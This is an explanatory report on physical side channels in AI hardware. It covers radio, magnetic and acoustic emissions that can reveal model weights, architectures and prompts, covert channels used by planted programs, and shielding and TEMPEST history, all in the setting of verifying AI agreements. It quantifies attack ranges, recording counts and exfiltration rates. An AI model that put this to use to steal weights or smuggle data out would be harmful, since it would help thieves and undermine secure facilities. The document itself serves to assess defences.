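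Stealing weights through a chip's emissions comes closest to being useful when the model was adapted from a public one. A common method called LoRA leaves the public weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, so a thief needs only the additional ones. A ministry that adapted an open model to its own documents this way would have far fewer secret weights to protect than a company with its own model.

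A language model runs once for every token it produces, and the researchers could also count these runs in the antenna's signal. Larger batches of requests took visibly longer. Someone listening from a metre away could therefore estimate how long the replies were and how busy the card was without guessing any weights.

### The design of a model, from across the room

*Peering Inside the Black-Box*, presented at a security conference in February 2026, describes ModelSpy, a system that recovers a model's architecture (the number of layers, their types, and settings such as their size) but not its weights. It needs only a single run of the model, which lasted 0.12 seconds on average.

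Xiao and colleagues trained ModelSpy on recordings of GPUs running thousands of neural networks whose designs they knew. They then tested it on 260 networks that were not in the training data, running on five NVIDIA consumer cards. With the antenna 1 metre away, ModelSpy identified the correct layer type for 97.6 per cent of the time points in the signal and got 94.0 per cent of the settings right.

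Scores such as 97.6 per cent do not measure the share of models that the system reconstructed perfectly, and missing a short layer entirely barely lowers them. When the researchers compared the reconstructed lists of layers with the real ones, they found errors equal to about 14 per cent of the list's length on average, and 20 per cent for ResNet-101, a deep image network. Even so, when the team rebuilt four image networks from the signals and trained them on the same data as the originals, the copies came within one percentage point of the originals' accuracy.

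With one of the cards, the researchers also varied the distance. The system correctly labelled 86.7 per cent of time points at 5 metres and 42.3 per cent at 7 metres, and they gave 6 metres as the working range. A preliminary test with a dish antenna worked from more than 10 metres. Walls of glass, wood and concrete lowered accuracy on the settings by at most about three percentage points. The distance and wall tests were separate, so they don't show that the system works at 6 metres through concrete.

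ModelSpy works best when its training data resembles the target. When the researchers trained it on one generation of cards and tested it on another, it labelled only 70.5 per cent of the time points correctly. It also did much worse when the target used a different software library from the one in the training data, unless they had trained it on both. It can't recognise a type of layer that was missing from its training. This last limit matters because a company's competitors would be most interested in the parts of its design that nobody else has.

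### Words from a small computer

A verifier might care more about what customers ask than about how the model works. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) tested whether emissions could reveal such queries. They ran the same Llama model on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap computer the size of a bank card, using its ordinary processor and no GPU. They held a probe against the underside of the board, fixed the processor's speed and had the computer mark when the relevant calculation began.

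The model produced 50 words about health and private life, such as "cancer" and "depression". After training on about 1,700 recordings per word, the researchers' software identified the word correctly in 97.2 per cent of new recordings. Choosing between 50 known words is much easier than reading free text, so the researchers also tried to reconstruct the internal numbers from which the model picks its next token. With these numbers they could rank all 128,256 tokens in the vocabulary.

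For words in the training set, the software's first guess was the correct token 94.3 per cent of the time. For 25 words the software had never encountered, the correct token was among its first 100 guesses in 67 per cent of cases but not among its first five. Such guesses would often reveal the subject of a conversation but not the word itself. When "clinic" was the unfamiliar word, for example, one version of the software guessed related terms such as "doctor" and "patient".

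The researchers then used the same internal numbers to reconstruct the user's prompts. The reconstructions contained the right keyword in 88.7 per cent of 1,024 cases. But all the test prompts asked the model to repeat a particular word, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method would work on real questions. The method also needs the model's own vocabulary table, which is public for Llama but would be secret for a company's private model. The researchers expect GPUs to be harder targets because they run faster and do more at once.

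| Experiment | Chip and distance | What the attacker had beforehand | Recordings | What came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BarraCUDA | Two Jetson boards, probe beside the chip | Model's design, known inputs (chosen ones on the newer board) | Up to 20 million | 9,564 and 316 parameters |
| Kraken, close up | Jetson Orin Nano, probe over the chip | Model's design, chosen inputs | 100,000 to 300,000 on average | All 288 weights of one layer |
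| Kraken, at a distance | RTX 4090, 1 metre, through glass | Model's design, known inputs, seven of eight weights | 2 million | Correct weight ranked 1st, 5th and 12th |
| ModelSpy | Five consumer cards, 1 metre | Similar cards to train on | One run | Architecture, 97.6 per cent of time points correct |
| Alhalawani and colleagues | Raspberry Pi 5, probe under the board | Public model, training recordings for each word | One per word | One of 50 words, 97.2 per cent correct |

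### Signals that someone sends on purpose

A program planted on the machine can send out a secret by varying the GPU's workload, so the thief doesn't need known inputs or millions of recordings. Xiao and colleagues demonstrated this with MagWhisper, which reached the 133 bit/s listed in the table of leak times. At that speed, a planted program would need about 19 minutes to send the 9,564 parameters that BarraCUDA recovered from the Jetson Nano.

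*MagWhisper* uses the magnetic field around the GPU's power cable to transmit data. The researchers' sensor could detect changes of about one nanotesla, or one hundred-thousandth of the field at the cable, but the signal reached no farther than 35 cm. In tests on three consumer cards, fewer than 1.2 per cent of the bits arrived wrong. Within that range, the signal passed through walls and out of a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves but not such slowly changing magnetic fields. *ODINI*, a 2018 experiment with an ordinary computer processor, had already shown that these fields can pass through metal that stops radio.

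The same program, unmodified, also changed the GPU's radio emissions. With a directional antenna, the researchers received the data 14 metres away, still at 133 bit/s and with fewer errors. A metal enclosure does help here, because the signal is an ordinary radio wave.

Earlier experiments on isolated computers reached higher speeds by other methods. In *RAMBO*, Guri (2024) used an ordinary computer's memory to send 1,000 bit/s over 3 metres and about 100 bit/s over 7 metres. BitJabber's inventors presented it in 2020 as the world's fastest electromagnetic covert channel. *New TrojPix Attack Leaks Data From Air-Gapped Systems via Video Cable Emissions* (The Hacker News, July 2026) reports a peak of 8.1 Mbit/s for a channel that uses video cables, and a range of 208 metres in a separate test. At that peak speed, sending a terabyte would take 11 days. In *TrojPix*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues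 create the signal by changing pixels imperceptibly, so the channel needs a video output. It probably threatens offices and control rooms more than racks of AI servers, which rarely have screens.

RAMBO also shows why distance alone is a weak defence against a deliberate sender. The signal was 38 dB above the noise at 50 cm and still 8 dB above it at 7 metres. By the Shannon–Hartley formula, this thousandfold drop in signal-to-noise ratio cuts the channel's capacity to a bit less than a quarter.

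### What changes if the listener is a verifier

None of the researchers took the position of a verifier in an AI agreement, so the link to verification is an inference from their results.

In the auditing environment, the verifier's computer already holds a copy of the model, so it does not need to recover the weights from emissions. The danger there is a deliberate transmitter like MagWhisper. Eavesdropping matters more in the main computer hall, where the verifier may have sensors but no access to the model. It could also matter for any audit that repeats a computation on the prover's own chips.

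The attacks on weights need known inputs, and a verifier could get them. If its auditors design the tests, as Baker and colleagues allow, they choose the inputs. In Cankaya's plan, the outside verifier sees only hashes, but its agents could sign up as customers, ask questions and later challenge the hashes that cover their own conversations. They would then know which text the chips processed and roughly when.

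Even a small audit programme could supply many recordings, because a language model uses its weights again for every token. About 300 checks are enough to catch a prover that falsifies 1 per cent of its records. If each of the 300 replies had 8,000 tokens, the chips would run the model 2.4 million times, more than in the Kraken experiment at 1 metre. This comparison overstates the attacker's chances, because Kraken repeated each input 500 times to average out the noise, and most of the neighbouring weights were known. Still, it suggests that limiting the number of audits won't protect the weights unless the prover also limits the length of the replies.

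Keeping all of a language model's weights secret gives some protection against correlation analysis. Before the first layer, the model converts each token into a long list of numbers, using a table that is part of the weights. This table was public in the Kraken experiment. If it is secret, an attacker who knows every word of a question still doesn't know the numbers that the first layer multiplies, which correlation analysis needs as a starting point. A prover that runs an adapted version of a public model doesn't have this protection.

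The other requirement is a receiver close to the chips, and the verifier's radio sensors in the hall could serve as one. To steal weights, someone would also have to get the sensors' recordings out of the hall. BarraCUDA's largest set of recordings contained about 8 trillion measurements, or 8 terabytes at one byte each. That is far too much to hide in an occasional alarm, but it fits on a single disk. Any sensor with a large memory is therefore a risk to the prover if an inspector is allowed to take it home for repair.

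Sensors that take fewer measurements per second would not necessarily be safe. BarraCUDA needed at least 5 billion measurements per second to detect any leak, but Kraken took only 4 million per second because its antenna's receiver was tuned to the GPU's clock frequency.

ModelSpy needs no known inputs and only a fraction of a second of signal. If a rack in a data centre radiated like a consumer card in a desktop computer, an inspector with a radio receiver could learn a model's architecture while walking past. The prover can search inspectors for receivers and run only public models during their visits, but neither precaution works against a listener outside the building.

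### No racks, and few tested defences

None of these experiments involved a data-centre GPU, a full server or a rack. The Jetson boards are small, the cards came from home computers, and the researchers recorded one device at a time. Horvath and colleagues only sketched an attack on data-centre chips. The attacker would first have to find every active block of processors on the chip, and might need a separate probe for each. This would make the attack more expensive, but they saw no reason why it should fail.

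Large models run across many chips, so an antenna in a hall would receive dozens or thousands of overlapping signals. Xiao and colleagues suggest using several antennas to separate them, but have not tried it. If the chips are working on different requests, their signals hide one another. During training, though, many chips often perform the same step at nearly the same time, and their signals might combine to reveal the model's architecture more clearly.

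Data-centre GPUs also usually have their memory in the same package as the processor, while consumer cards spread it across the circuit board. The shorter connections may radiate less, which could weaken the memory-related signals that ModelSpy relies on. Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2025) warn in *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, a survey of attacks on AI hardware, that new types of chip reach the market before anyone fully understands their side channels. A few days of measurements beside a working rack would settle much of this uncertainty.

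Only a few of the experiments tested a possible defence. In one, locking the memory speed replaced one leak with another. The clearest other example is a test of Wi-Fi interference with ModelSpy. A busy Wi-Fi transmitter 1 metre from the computer cut the share of correctly labelled time points from 97.1 to 88.4 per cent, but at 2 metres it made almost no difference. An ordinary transmitter on a neighbouring frequency is thus a poor jammer, but the researchers did not try a strong one on the right frequencies.

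The researchers note that the GPU's signal covers the whole range from 5 to 6 GHz, so effective jamming would also disrupt Wi-Fi. A computer hall can do without Wi-Fi, but the noise would also hide a cheating prover's transmissions from the sensors that search for them. The researchers also suggest running decoy models on the same GPU, which would slow down the real work.

Horvath and colleagues say metal shielding would stop the leak that Kraken found at a distance, but they did not test it. By the rule for correlation analysis, shielding that weakened the signal by 40 dB might raise the number of recordings needed from 2 million to 20 billion. At 100 recordings per second, these would take more than six years.

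In principle, a model's architecture needs less protection. Without reflections, a signal is about 17 dB weaker at 7 metres than at 1 metre, and at 7 metres ModelSpy got most of its labels wrong. A larger antenna could recover some of that loss, as could averaging over many runs, since the architecture does not change between them.

Metal shielding blocks the radio signals that travel for metres. Slowly changing magnetic fields pass through metal, but they faded within 35 cm in the MagWhisper tests. This suggests using both shielding and distance in the auditing environment, by putting the verifier's computers in their own metal enclosures, well away from the walls and from any equipment that the verifier can later remove.

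Software can also make a chip's emissions harder to interpret. *Beyond TVLA* (2026), a paper on detecting leaks from neural networks, describes two main methods. Masking mixes random numbers into the calculation so that the emissions no longer depend directly on the weights, but it can require a lot of extra computation. Shuffling randomises the order of the multiplications, so the attacker doesn't know which moment in a recording corresponds to which weight.

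*Double Strike* (2026) describes an attack that breaks a family of countermeasures based on approximate calculation. Shuffling is also vulnerable, because the chip has to generate the random order and that step can leak. *Make Shuffling Great Again* (2025) proposes a hardened way to generate the order.

Shuffling may also conflict with Cankaya's audits, which depend on repeating a computation exactly, down to the rounding. Models that use whole-number weights and totals avoid the problem. Provers running other models would have to record the random order and hand it over with the rest of the data. The verifier's computer in the auditing environment would then hold the information needed to undo the shuffling, and could leak the random seed that generated the order in just a few hundred bits.

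## Experiments on sound and vibration as a way out

A metal enclosure that contains a chip's radio waves still needs openings for cooling air, and sound escapes through them. Genkin, Shamir and Tromer (2013) recorded a computer's faint whine through a double layer of metal honeycomb made to block radio emissions. When they covered the honeycomb with cardboard, the signal disappeared. A prover therefore has to deal with sound separately from radio, though some remedies are cheap.

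### How a computer makes noise

Fans make most of the noise in an air-cooled server room. Each blade pushes a little air as it passes, which produces a hum with a frequency of

f = n × R / 60 hertz,

where n is the number of blades and R is the speed in turns per minute. A seven-blade fan at 3,000 turns a minute hums at 350 Hz. The noise grows with the fifth power of the speed, according to Guri, Solewicz and colleagues (2016), in *Fansmitter*, so a fan that doubles its speed gives off about 32 times as much sound. Servers speed up their fans when the chips get hot, and the hum follows the workload with some delay. In liquid-cooled racks, pumps add their own tone, much of which travels along the pipes.

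The electronics make a quieter, higher sound. A voltage regulator keeps the supply voltage steady as the processor's demand for power varies. The changing currents make the regulator's capacitors and coils vibrate slightly, producing a whine that is partly above the range of human hearing.

No microphone can follow a chip's individual steps, which take about a billionth of a second. Ordinary microphones reach about 20 kHz and ultrasound microphones a few hundred kHz. At higher frequencies, air absorbs the sound within a short distance. A listener can hear only patterns that last much longer, such as a calculation that draws a distinctive amount of power for several thousandths of a second.

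### Keys

*SoK*, a survey of leaks through sound (Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues, 2023), describes how British intelligence eavesdropped on a rotor machine in the Egyptian embassy in London in the 1950s and recovered its secret key. According to Peter Wright, a former MI5 officer, they did it by tapping a telephone that the embassy itself had put in the cipher room, so they needed no unfamiliar device there.

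Genkin and colleagues similarly extracted complete 4,096-bit keys for RSA, a common encryption method, from laptops within an hour. A mobile phone 30 cm from the laptop was sometimes enough, and a sensitive microphone with a parabolic reflector worked from 4 metres. When two of the team presented early results in 2004, the range was 20 cm and the computer's case had to be open.

Extracting 4,096 bits in an hour works out to about one bit a second. The team got around the slowness of the sound signal by choosing the messages that the laptop decrypted. Each message made a long stretch of the calculation depend on a single bit of the key. In one example, the whine had a strong component at 35.2 kHz if the bit was 0 and at 38.1 kHz if it was 1. They could deliver these messages by e-mail, because a popular mail program decrypted them automatically.

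Fan noise did not prevent the attack, because it lies mostly below 10 kHz and a filter removes it. The team argued that having several computers in a room would not prevent it either, because each machine sounds slightly different and a listener can locate it. The attack depended on the details of one program, GnuPG, whose developers released a corrected version on the day the results became public. The usual countermeasure is to mix a random number into each message before decrypting it, so that the attacker no longer knows what the machine is working on. Whether other encryption software was vulnerable was an open question.

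Wang and colleagues point out that the victim can also notice an attacker who has to send messages, which they call an active attack, more easily than one who listens silently.

### Load levels and the names of models

Fan noise reveals much less than a key. In *Machine Learning Based Framework for Estimation of Data Center Power*, Karimi and Arab (2020) trained software to sort 20-second stretches of sound into four levels of server power. They used nearly six hours of recordings from a quiet laboratory and another six from a working data centre shared by several firms. The software was right 97 per cent of the time in the laboratory and 85 per cent in the data centre, where air conditioning added to the noise.

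Four levels every 20 seconds amount to at most 0.1 bits a second, and those bits describe only how hard the servers are working. The test was also easy in that the researchers picked test samples at random from the recordings they used for training, so the software was never tested on a different day or in a different room. A verifier could still use this kind of leak to tell when a large job starts and stops. In Cankaya's design, the verifier can already estimate how busy the data centre is by counting hashes, so the sound would add little.

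The whine of a computer's electronics can reveal something about the model it is running. In *Music to My Ears*, Arefin and Serwadda (2024) opened the side of a desktop computer with an NVIDIA consumer card and pointed a small microphone at it while the computer ran ten well-known image networks. They then used software trained on recordings from other days to identify each network. At 10 cm the software was right 85.5 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent for random guessing. At 120 cm its accuracy fell to 49 per cent, although a different classification method still reached 62.5 per cent on the same recordings.

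The attack did badly on modified networks. When the software was trained only on the ten originals and had to match altered versions to the right family, its best score on that card was 42 per cent, against 11 per cent for guessing. Arefin and Serwadda do not know how it would perform on a design very different from those in the training data, and a company's secret model may well have such a design. With an antenna at a similar distance, ModelSpy worked out the layers of networks that were not in its training data.

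### Has anyone stolen weights or prompts by sound?

No published experiment appears to have extracted information from an AI data centre through sound or vibration. The closest is the work by Arefin and Serwadda, who knew of no earlier attack on neural networks through sound. In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, Maia and Xiao (2021) recovered the designs of networks with a three-dollar sensor that measured the magnetic field of a GPU's power cable, not sound.

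Weights are much harder to recover than keys because each measurement mixes the effects of so many of them. As a rough calculation, suppose a model has a billion weights and takes a hundredth of a second to produce a token. A microphone that takes 160,000 measurements a second, like the one in the GPU experiment, would get 1,600 measurements per token, each mixing the effects of about 625,000 weights. The radio receiver in the Kraken experiments took 4 million measurements a second, which would mean about 25,000 weights per measurement.

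If the other weights act as random noise, the number of recordings an attacker needs grows in proportion to the number of weights blended together. The microphone would then need about 25 times as many recordings as the antenna, or 50 million instead of 2 million, even if the sound were as clear as the radio signal. The sound is almost certainly much less clear, because the regulator smooths out fast changes before they reach the parts that vibrate. If it were 30 dB worse, a figure chosen only for illustration, the attacker would need 1,000 times more recordings, or 50 billion, which would take about 16 years at 100 per second.

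These numbers make stealing weights by sound look impractical, though they don't prove it impossible. Genkin and colleagues overcame a similar difficulty by finding inputs that made one bit of a key change the sound for many milliseconds. A single weight affects one multiplication among a billion, and nobody seems to have found a way to magnify its effect like that.

Prompts have the same problem. Even for radio, the closest result at a distance comes from Horvath and colleagues, who found that the signal changed detectably with the model's inputs, which is far from reading them. The length of a reply might be easier to measure. If each token takes a hundredth of a second, the workload repeats about 100 times a second, which is slow enough for any microphone. Researchers have already counted these repetitions with an antenna, and it would be cheap to test whether a microphone can do the same.

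A spy who can place a microphone a metre from a GPU can usually place an antenna there too, and the antenna will pick up more information. Sound matters most where metal shielding blocks radio waves but open air vents let sound out.

### Sending data through the air

Planted programs can send data by sound as well as by radio. In the *Fansmitter* experiments of 2016, a planted program varied the speed of an ordinary computer's fans, and a mobile phone in the same room received the data. Guri and colleagues reported speeds of up to 900 bits an hour and distances of up to 8 metres. At that speed, sending a 256-bit key takes 17 minutes. The experiments were meant to show that a secure computer can still leak data by sound after its loudspeakers are removed.

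Later experiments used other everyday parts. In *PIXHELL Attack* (Guri, 2024), the coils and capacitors of a computer screen produced the sound, and a receiver picked it up 2 metres away. *SmartAttack* (Guri, 2025) reported sending data from ordinary loudspeakers to a smartwatch, at pitches that few people can hear, at up to 50 bit/s over distances of more than 6 metres.

The results for a laptop's loudspeakers at that speed were uneven, with one bit in eight wrong at 6 metres, none at 7, and nothing arriving intact at 8. Nearly all the error rates are multiples of 1/24, so each test probably used only about 24 bits. At 5 bit/s the laptop's signal arrived without error at every distance up to 9 metres. AI servers commonly have fans, but not screens or loudspeakers.

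Purpose-built hardware is much faster. It uses ultrasonic transducers, small components that turn an electrical signal into vibration and back. MIRI lists laboratory results in which transducers reached 800 kbit/s over 0.7 metres of air and 180 kbit/s over 6 metres. They reached 2 Mbit/s through 50 mm of aluminium and 17.37 Mbit/s through 63.5 mm of steel.

| Sender | Path | Speed | 256-bit key | 70 GB model |
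|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer fans | Air, up to 8 m | 0.25 bit/s | 17 minutes | 71,000 years |
| Loudspeakers | Air, about 6 m | 50 bit/s | 5 seconds | 355 years |
| Transducers | Air, 6 m | 180 kbit/s | 0.001 seconds | 36 days |
| Transducers | Two steel plates with 100 mm of fluid between | 19.2 kbit/s | 0.01 seconds | 11 months |
| Transducers | 63.5 mm of steel | 17.37 Mbit/s | 0.00001 seconds | 9 hours |

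The fastest transducers send data almost 350,000 times as fast as the loudspeakers. Stock hardware can leak keys and short secrets by sound, but leaking a large model would require special hardware.

That hardware is also much harder to get into place. A program can arrive in a software update, but someone has to install a transducer inside the facility and a receiver on the other side of the barrier. In the experiments with metal, the researchers pressed the transducers onto clean, flat surfaces with a layer of gel. Devices that send through air have to be exposed, so an inspector can see them, and MIRI notes that AI servers have no legitimate use for such devices.

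### Why metal stops some sound and carries the rest

Whether sound passes from one material into another depends on their acoustic impedance, which is the density multiplied by the speed of sound. If one material's impedance is r times the other's, the share of the energy that crosses the boundary is

T = 4r / (1 + r)².

Sound passing through a steel panel crosses two boundaries, from air to steel and from steel to air. Steel's acoustic impedance is roughly 100,000 times that of air, so only about 0.004 per cent of the energy gets through at each boundary, a loss of 44 dB. The two losses add up to 88 dB, which is the figure MIRI gives for a single panel.

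The 88 dB figure treats the two faces as separate barriers, which is a fair approximation only if the panel is thick enough. A thin sheet moves back and forth as a whole, and engineers estimate its effect from its weight:

loss ≈ 20 log₁₀(π f m / 413) dB,

where f is the frequency, m is the mass in kilograms per square metre, and 413 is the impedance of air. One millimetre of steel weighs about 7.85 kg per square metre. It weakens a 50 kHz signal by about 70 dB, but a 350 Hz fan hum by only about 26 dB. Sheet metal thus works well against ultrasound and rather poorly against the slow signals that ordinary fans can send.

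A cryptographic key is so short that it could leak even through a panel that blocks most of the signal. Suppose a transducer uses the band from 55 to 400 kHz and its signal would reach a receiver 30 dB above the noise without a panel. If the panel weakens the signal by 70 dB, the Shannon–Hartley formula still allows about 50 bit/s, enough to send a key in five seconds. With a loss of 88 dB, it allows 0.8 bit/s, enough to send a key in about five minutes. Real equipment would fall well short of these rates at such weak signals, but a prover worried about leaked keys should add noise as well as metal panels.

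Openings weaken the barrier, as with the honeycomb mesh. A right-angled bend in a duct reduces the ultrasound passing through it, by 15 to 25 dB per bend according to MIRI.

Pipes are harder to secure because a vibration can enter the pipe wall or the water on one side of a barrier and travel to the other side without passing through air. Steel's impedance is only about 31 times that of water, so each crossing between them loses about 9 dB, compared with 44 dB between steel and air. One experiment cited by MIRI sent 4 Mbit/s through layers of steel, water and steel.

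That experiment sent the sound only a short distance, across the layers. A thief would have to send it along many metres of pipe, past bends, valves and pumps. MIRI calls water-filled pipes excellent carriers of sound and expects them to allow far more than a few hundred bits per second. But it found few strong case studies, so the capacity of a data centre's cooling loop is unknown. To interrupt the path, the prover has to put air in it, for instance by letting the water fall freely into a tank and standing the racks on vibration-damping mounts.

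### A box in the hall, a pipe in the wall, a phone in a pocket

Genkin and colleagues suggested that a thief could place a server with a good microphone inside it in a hall where companies rent space for their own servers, and extract keys from the machines around it. They did not try this, and a hall full of racks is louder than the rooms in which they worked. But the verifier in an AI agreement has a similar opportunity, since its taps and sensors are in the hall with the prover's consent.

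A hidden microphone in such a box, taking 160,000 12-bit measurements a second, would record about 21 GB a day. But a program inside the box could analyse the recording and keep only a key of a few thousand bits, so even a box with very little memory would be a risk if someone later took it away.

Sound sensors are harder to deal with because they could also record what the prover's staff say to each other, which might be more useful to a foreign intelligence service than anything the machines reveal. A sensor built to respond only above 20 kHz would miss most of the conversation and could still detect ultrasonic transmitters. It would also miss fan signals, so the prover and verifier would have to weigh the risk of eavesdropping against the risk of leaving those signals undetected.

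Even ten bits could matter in the auditing environment, and a program that used the fans of the verifier's computers as Fansmitter did would send that many in 40 seconds. The simplest precaution is for the prover to keep the fans at a constant speed, using equipment that the verifier's computers cannot access. The room should also have no loudspeakers.

The cooling pipes and the floor of that room also extend past the boundary. A receiver could sit on the far end of a pipe, in a plant room or even outside the building, where the prover may not think to look for microphones. Optical fibre can also serve as the receiver. Commercial instruments measure tiny strains along a fibre, which makes it a row of vibration sensors that can stretch for kilometres. MIRI expects optimised hardware could carry megabits per second this way.

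This affects the verifier's own link, a fibre that leaves the hall by agreement. The prover's re-transmission equipment would stop a measuring pulse sent in from outside, but the pulse would still reach the fibre up to that equipment. If the equipment is at the wall, the verifier can't measure the fibre inside the hall, but if it is next to the tap, the whole length of fibre up to it could serve as a microphone.

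Inspectors' own devices pose a simpler risk. In 2013, a phone 30 cm from a laptop was enough to extract a cryptographic key, and phones and watches have received data from planted programs. An inspector's phone could also record typing. Each key on a keyboard sounds slightly different because it strikes a different part of the plate underneath. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment in which attackers recovered 94 per cent of keystrokes without relying on the patterns of ordinary language, so the method would also work on passwords. *Domain-Invariant and Language-Model-Assisted Acoustic Side-Channel Attacks on Keyboards* (2026) attributes the threat's return to better microphones, advances in machine learning and people working in public places.

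A ban on phones and watches removes most of this risk, but Guri warns that people try to get around such bans and that enforcing them takes constant effort. Ultrasound detectors can help, although motion sensors and industrial machines set them off too. The prover can also avoid typing secrets while visitors are within earshot.

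## Government limits on compromising emissions

The United States began limiting the stray signals of its own cipher machines in the 1940s. The programme that grew out of this, cover-named TEMPEST, deals with the prover's main worry about radio, that a listener outside can work out what a machine inside is processing. Most of the early history comes from the National Security Agency (NSA), including *TEMPEST*, an article Jeffrey Friedman wrote for its internal journal in 1972, and Boak (1973), a collection of lectures David Boak gave to interns and other employees in 1966.

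### A spike on an oscilloscope

During the Second World War, the US Army and Navy encrypted teletypewriter messages with a mixing device from Bell Telephone. In 1943, a Bell researcher noticed a spike on an oscilloscope in a distant part of the laboratory each time the device advanced. Closer study showed that the spikes revealed the unencrypted message.

The Army's Signal Corps doubted that anyone could recover text from cipher equipment's emissions outside a laboratory and asked for proof. Bell's engineers moved into a building on Varick Street in New York, about 25 metres from a Signal Corps cipher centre, and recorded signals for an hour. Three or four hours later they had recovered about 75 per cent of the text.

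Bell found that the signals escaped as radio waves, currents along power and signal lines, and magnetic fields. Bell suggested shielding, filters, and masking (making enough electrical noise to hide the signal). Bell's shielded and filtered device trapped heat, and operators could hardly reach the controls. The Signal Corps rejected the device and told commanders to control a zone about 30 metres across around each centre.

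The problem was then largely forgotten until 1951, when the CIA read plain text from the same device 400 metres down its signal line. The NSA's predecessor ordered intelligence sites to control the area within 60 metres, run at least ten teletypewriters at once so that their signals masked one another, or obtain a waiver. It chose 60 metres because that was the largest zone most stations could control, not because of any measurement.

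Every other cipher machine the engineers tested also radiated. They rewired teletypewriters so that each character produced one spike instead of five, but the spike's size still varied with the character, so analysts could read it. They also tried hydraulics in place of electricity. The Naval Research Laboratory made the breakthrough in late 1956 by cutting the signal voltage from 60 or 120 volts to one or two. Parts that an eavesdropper could in theory exploit from 800 metres became undetectable beyond 6 metres. But users feared that low voltages would make the equipment unreliable, so the NSA made them optional, and almost every site went without full suppression.

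There is little evidence that anyone attacked American machines this way. In 1962, an officer in Japan found a hidden antenna on a hospital about 30 metres from his cipher centre, but it was gone the next day. In his NSA lectures, Boak guessed that a few installations were probably under attack, and that the attackers got only fragments, at great cost.

### Secret limits and a public demonstration

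In 1958, the US military adopted a general rule that equipment for secret work should not radiate detectably beyond 50 feet, or about 15 metres. The figure was somewhat arbitrary, but designers needed a target. A companion document, NAG-1, specified the test procedures, the sensitivity of the instruments and a set of curves. If a machine's emissions rose above a curve, the tester had to assume that someone could detect them beyond 15 metres.

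The same policy specified which parts of the subject were classified. Neither history fully explains the secrecy, but two reasons are likely. A foreign listener could have used the curves to learn how strong a signal to expect at the fence. American intelligence was also interested in exploiting other countries' emissions, and Boak mentioned a modest trend in that direction. The NSA declassified Friedman's article only in April 2008, according to Interference Technology's *National Security Agency Declassifies Report on TEMPEST*, and still withheld the passage headed "Seismics".

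The public learned of the danger in 1985. According to MIRI, the researcher Wim van Eck showed that year that someone in a van outside a building could pick up a computer screen's emissions with an antenna and reconstruct the picture on a television. Screens then drew each image line by line with an electron beam, whose strength set the brightness of each point. The stray radio signal varied with the beam's strength, and televisions drew pictures in much the same way, so they could display the signal as an image.

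Flat screens have no electron beam, but their video cables still radiate, as the TrojPix experiments showed. Those experiments needed a planted program, whereas van Eck only had to receive the emissions.

### Four kinds of control

Designing equipment to emit less from the start is the cheapest control. Boak described it as much cheaper than modifying tens of thousands of existing machines. A prover that buys its GPUs from NVIDIA or AMD can't redesign them, so it has to rely mainly on the other controls.

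Shielding and filters contain the signals that remain, the first in the air and the second on the cables.

Another control is to separate "red" circuits, which carry readable secrets, from "black" circuits, which carry encrypted or ordinary data. A black cable that runs close to red equipment can pick up its signals, and Power Systems Design notes that engineers may then have to treat the cable as red. Boak described a worse case, in which traces of the readable text reach a radio transmitter and travel out with the encrypted message. An enemy could then study the traces at leisure in its own laboratory. The NSA had no proven case of this, but Cankaya's re-transmission equipment guards against a similar leak in a fibre.

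The last control is a zone outside the walls large enough to keep listeners away. This fails when a machine's emissions are too strong. Field tests showed that the Flexowriter, an automatic typewriter, could be read from up to 1 kilometre away. A government committee wanted a 120-metre zone around each one, even if it handled only low-grade secrets inside the United States. Most users couldn't afford the fixes, and either stopped using the machines or worked under waivers.

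By 1965, the NSA had realised that the controls can partly replace one another. A machine that radiates very little may not need a filter on its signal line, and a machine in a missile silo may need no radio suppression.

### What distance and metal are worth in decibels

The power of a radio signal in free space falls with the square of the distance. Moving a listener from 1 metre to 100 metres therefore costs

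20 × log₁₀(100 / 1) = 40 dB,

which is a factor of 10,000. A good shielded room may take off another 100 dB. Decibels add, so the total loss is 140 dB, a factor of 100 trillion.

The Kraken researchers used 2 million recordings at 1 metre to narrow down a single weight, and each further 10 dB of loss multiplies the number by ten. At 100 recordings per second, the listener would need:

| Position of the listener | Total loss | Recordings | Time |
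|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m, no shield | 0 dB | 2 million | 6 hours |
| 100 m, no shield | 40 dB | 20 billion | 6 years |
| 100 m, 30 dB shield | 70 dB | 20 trillion | 6,000 years |
| 100 m, 100 dB shield | 140 dB | 2 × 10²⁰ | 63 billion years |

Signal loss in real buildings differs from the formula. In the RAMBO tests, the signal lost 30 dB between 50 centimetres and 7 metres, where the formula gives 23 dB. A listener can also recover some of the loss, and an antenna with 30 dB more gain would recover three-quarters of the decibels lost over the 100 metres.

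A deliberate transmitter is harder to silence. If its signal is 20 dB above the noise at 1 metre, across a band 1 GHz wide, a loss of 140 dB leaves it 120 dB below the noise. The Shannon–Hartley limit is still about 0.0014 bit/s, enough to send a 256-bit key in two days. A real receiver would do far worse, but a leak of ten bits may matter in the auditing environment, which therefore needs searches for transmitters as well as thick walls.

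### Secure rooms and how engineers test them

American agencies handle their most sensitive intelligence in SCIFs (sensitive compartmented information facilities). Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705) sets the rules for building them, and the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2020) gives the details. According to the Security Industry Association (2026), a trade body, a January 2025 memorandum requires every SCIF in the United States to comply by the end of 2028.

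Complying with ICD 705 does not guarantee much radio shielding. In Compliance's *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design*, a guide for engineers, reports that a TEMPEST specialist decides whether each room needs shielding, which is usually metal foil between two layers of drywall. The guide found no required level of attenuation in ICD 705. DAVIS Construction's *ICD 705 RF Shielding Requirements* (2025) reports that new guidelines require at least 40 dB from 10 kHz to 10 GHz. The rule may have changed between the two publications, but the 40 dB figure relies on a construction company's account.

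The stricter document is NSA 94-106, the NSA's *Specification for Shielded Enclosures* (1994). The agency marked it for official use only but released it after a freedom-of-information appeal. It covers frequencies from 1 kHz to 10 GHz and requires as much as 100 dB of shielding at the top of that range. To meet it, a builder has to put metal on all six sides of the enclosure, fit a special door, filter every wire and treat every opening for a pipe or duct.

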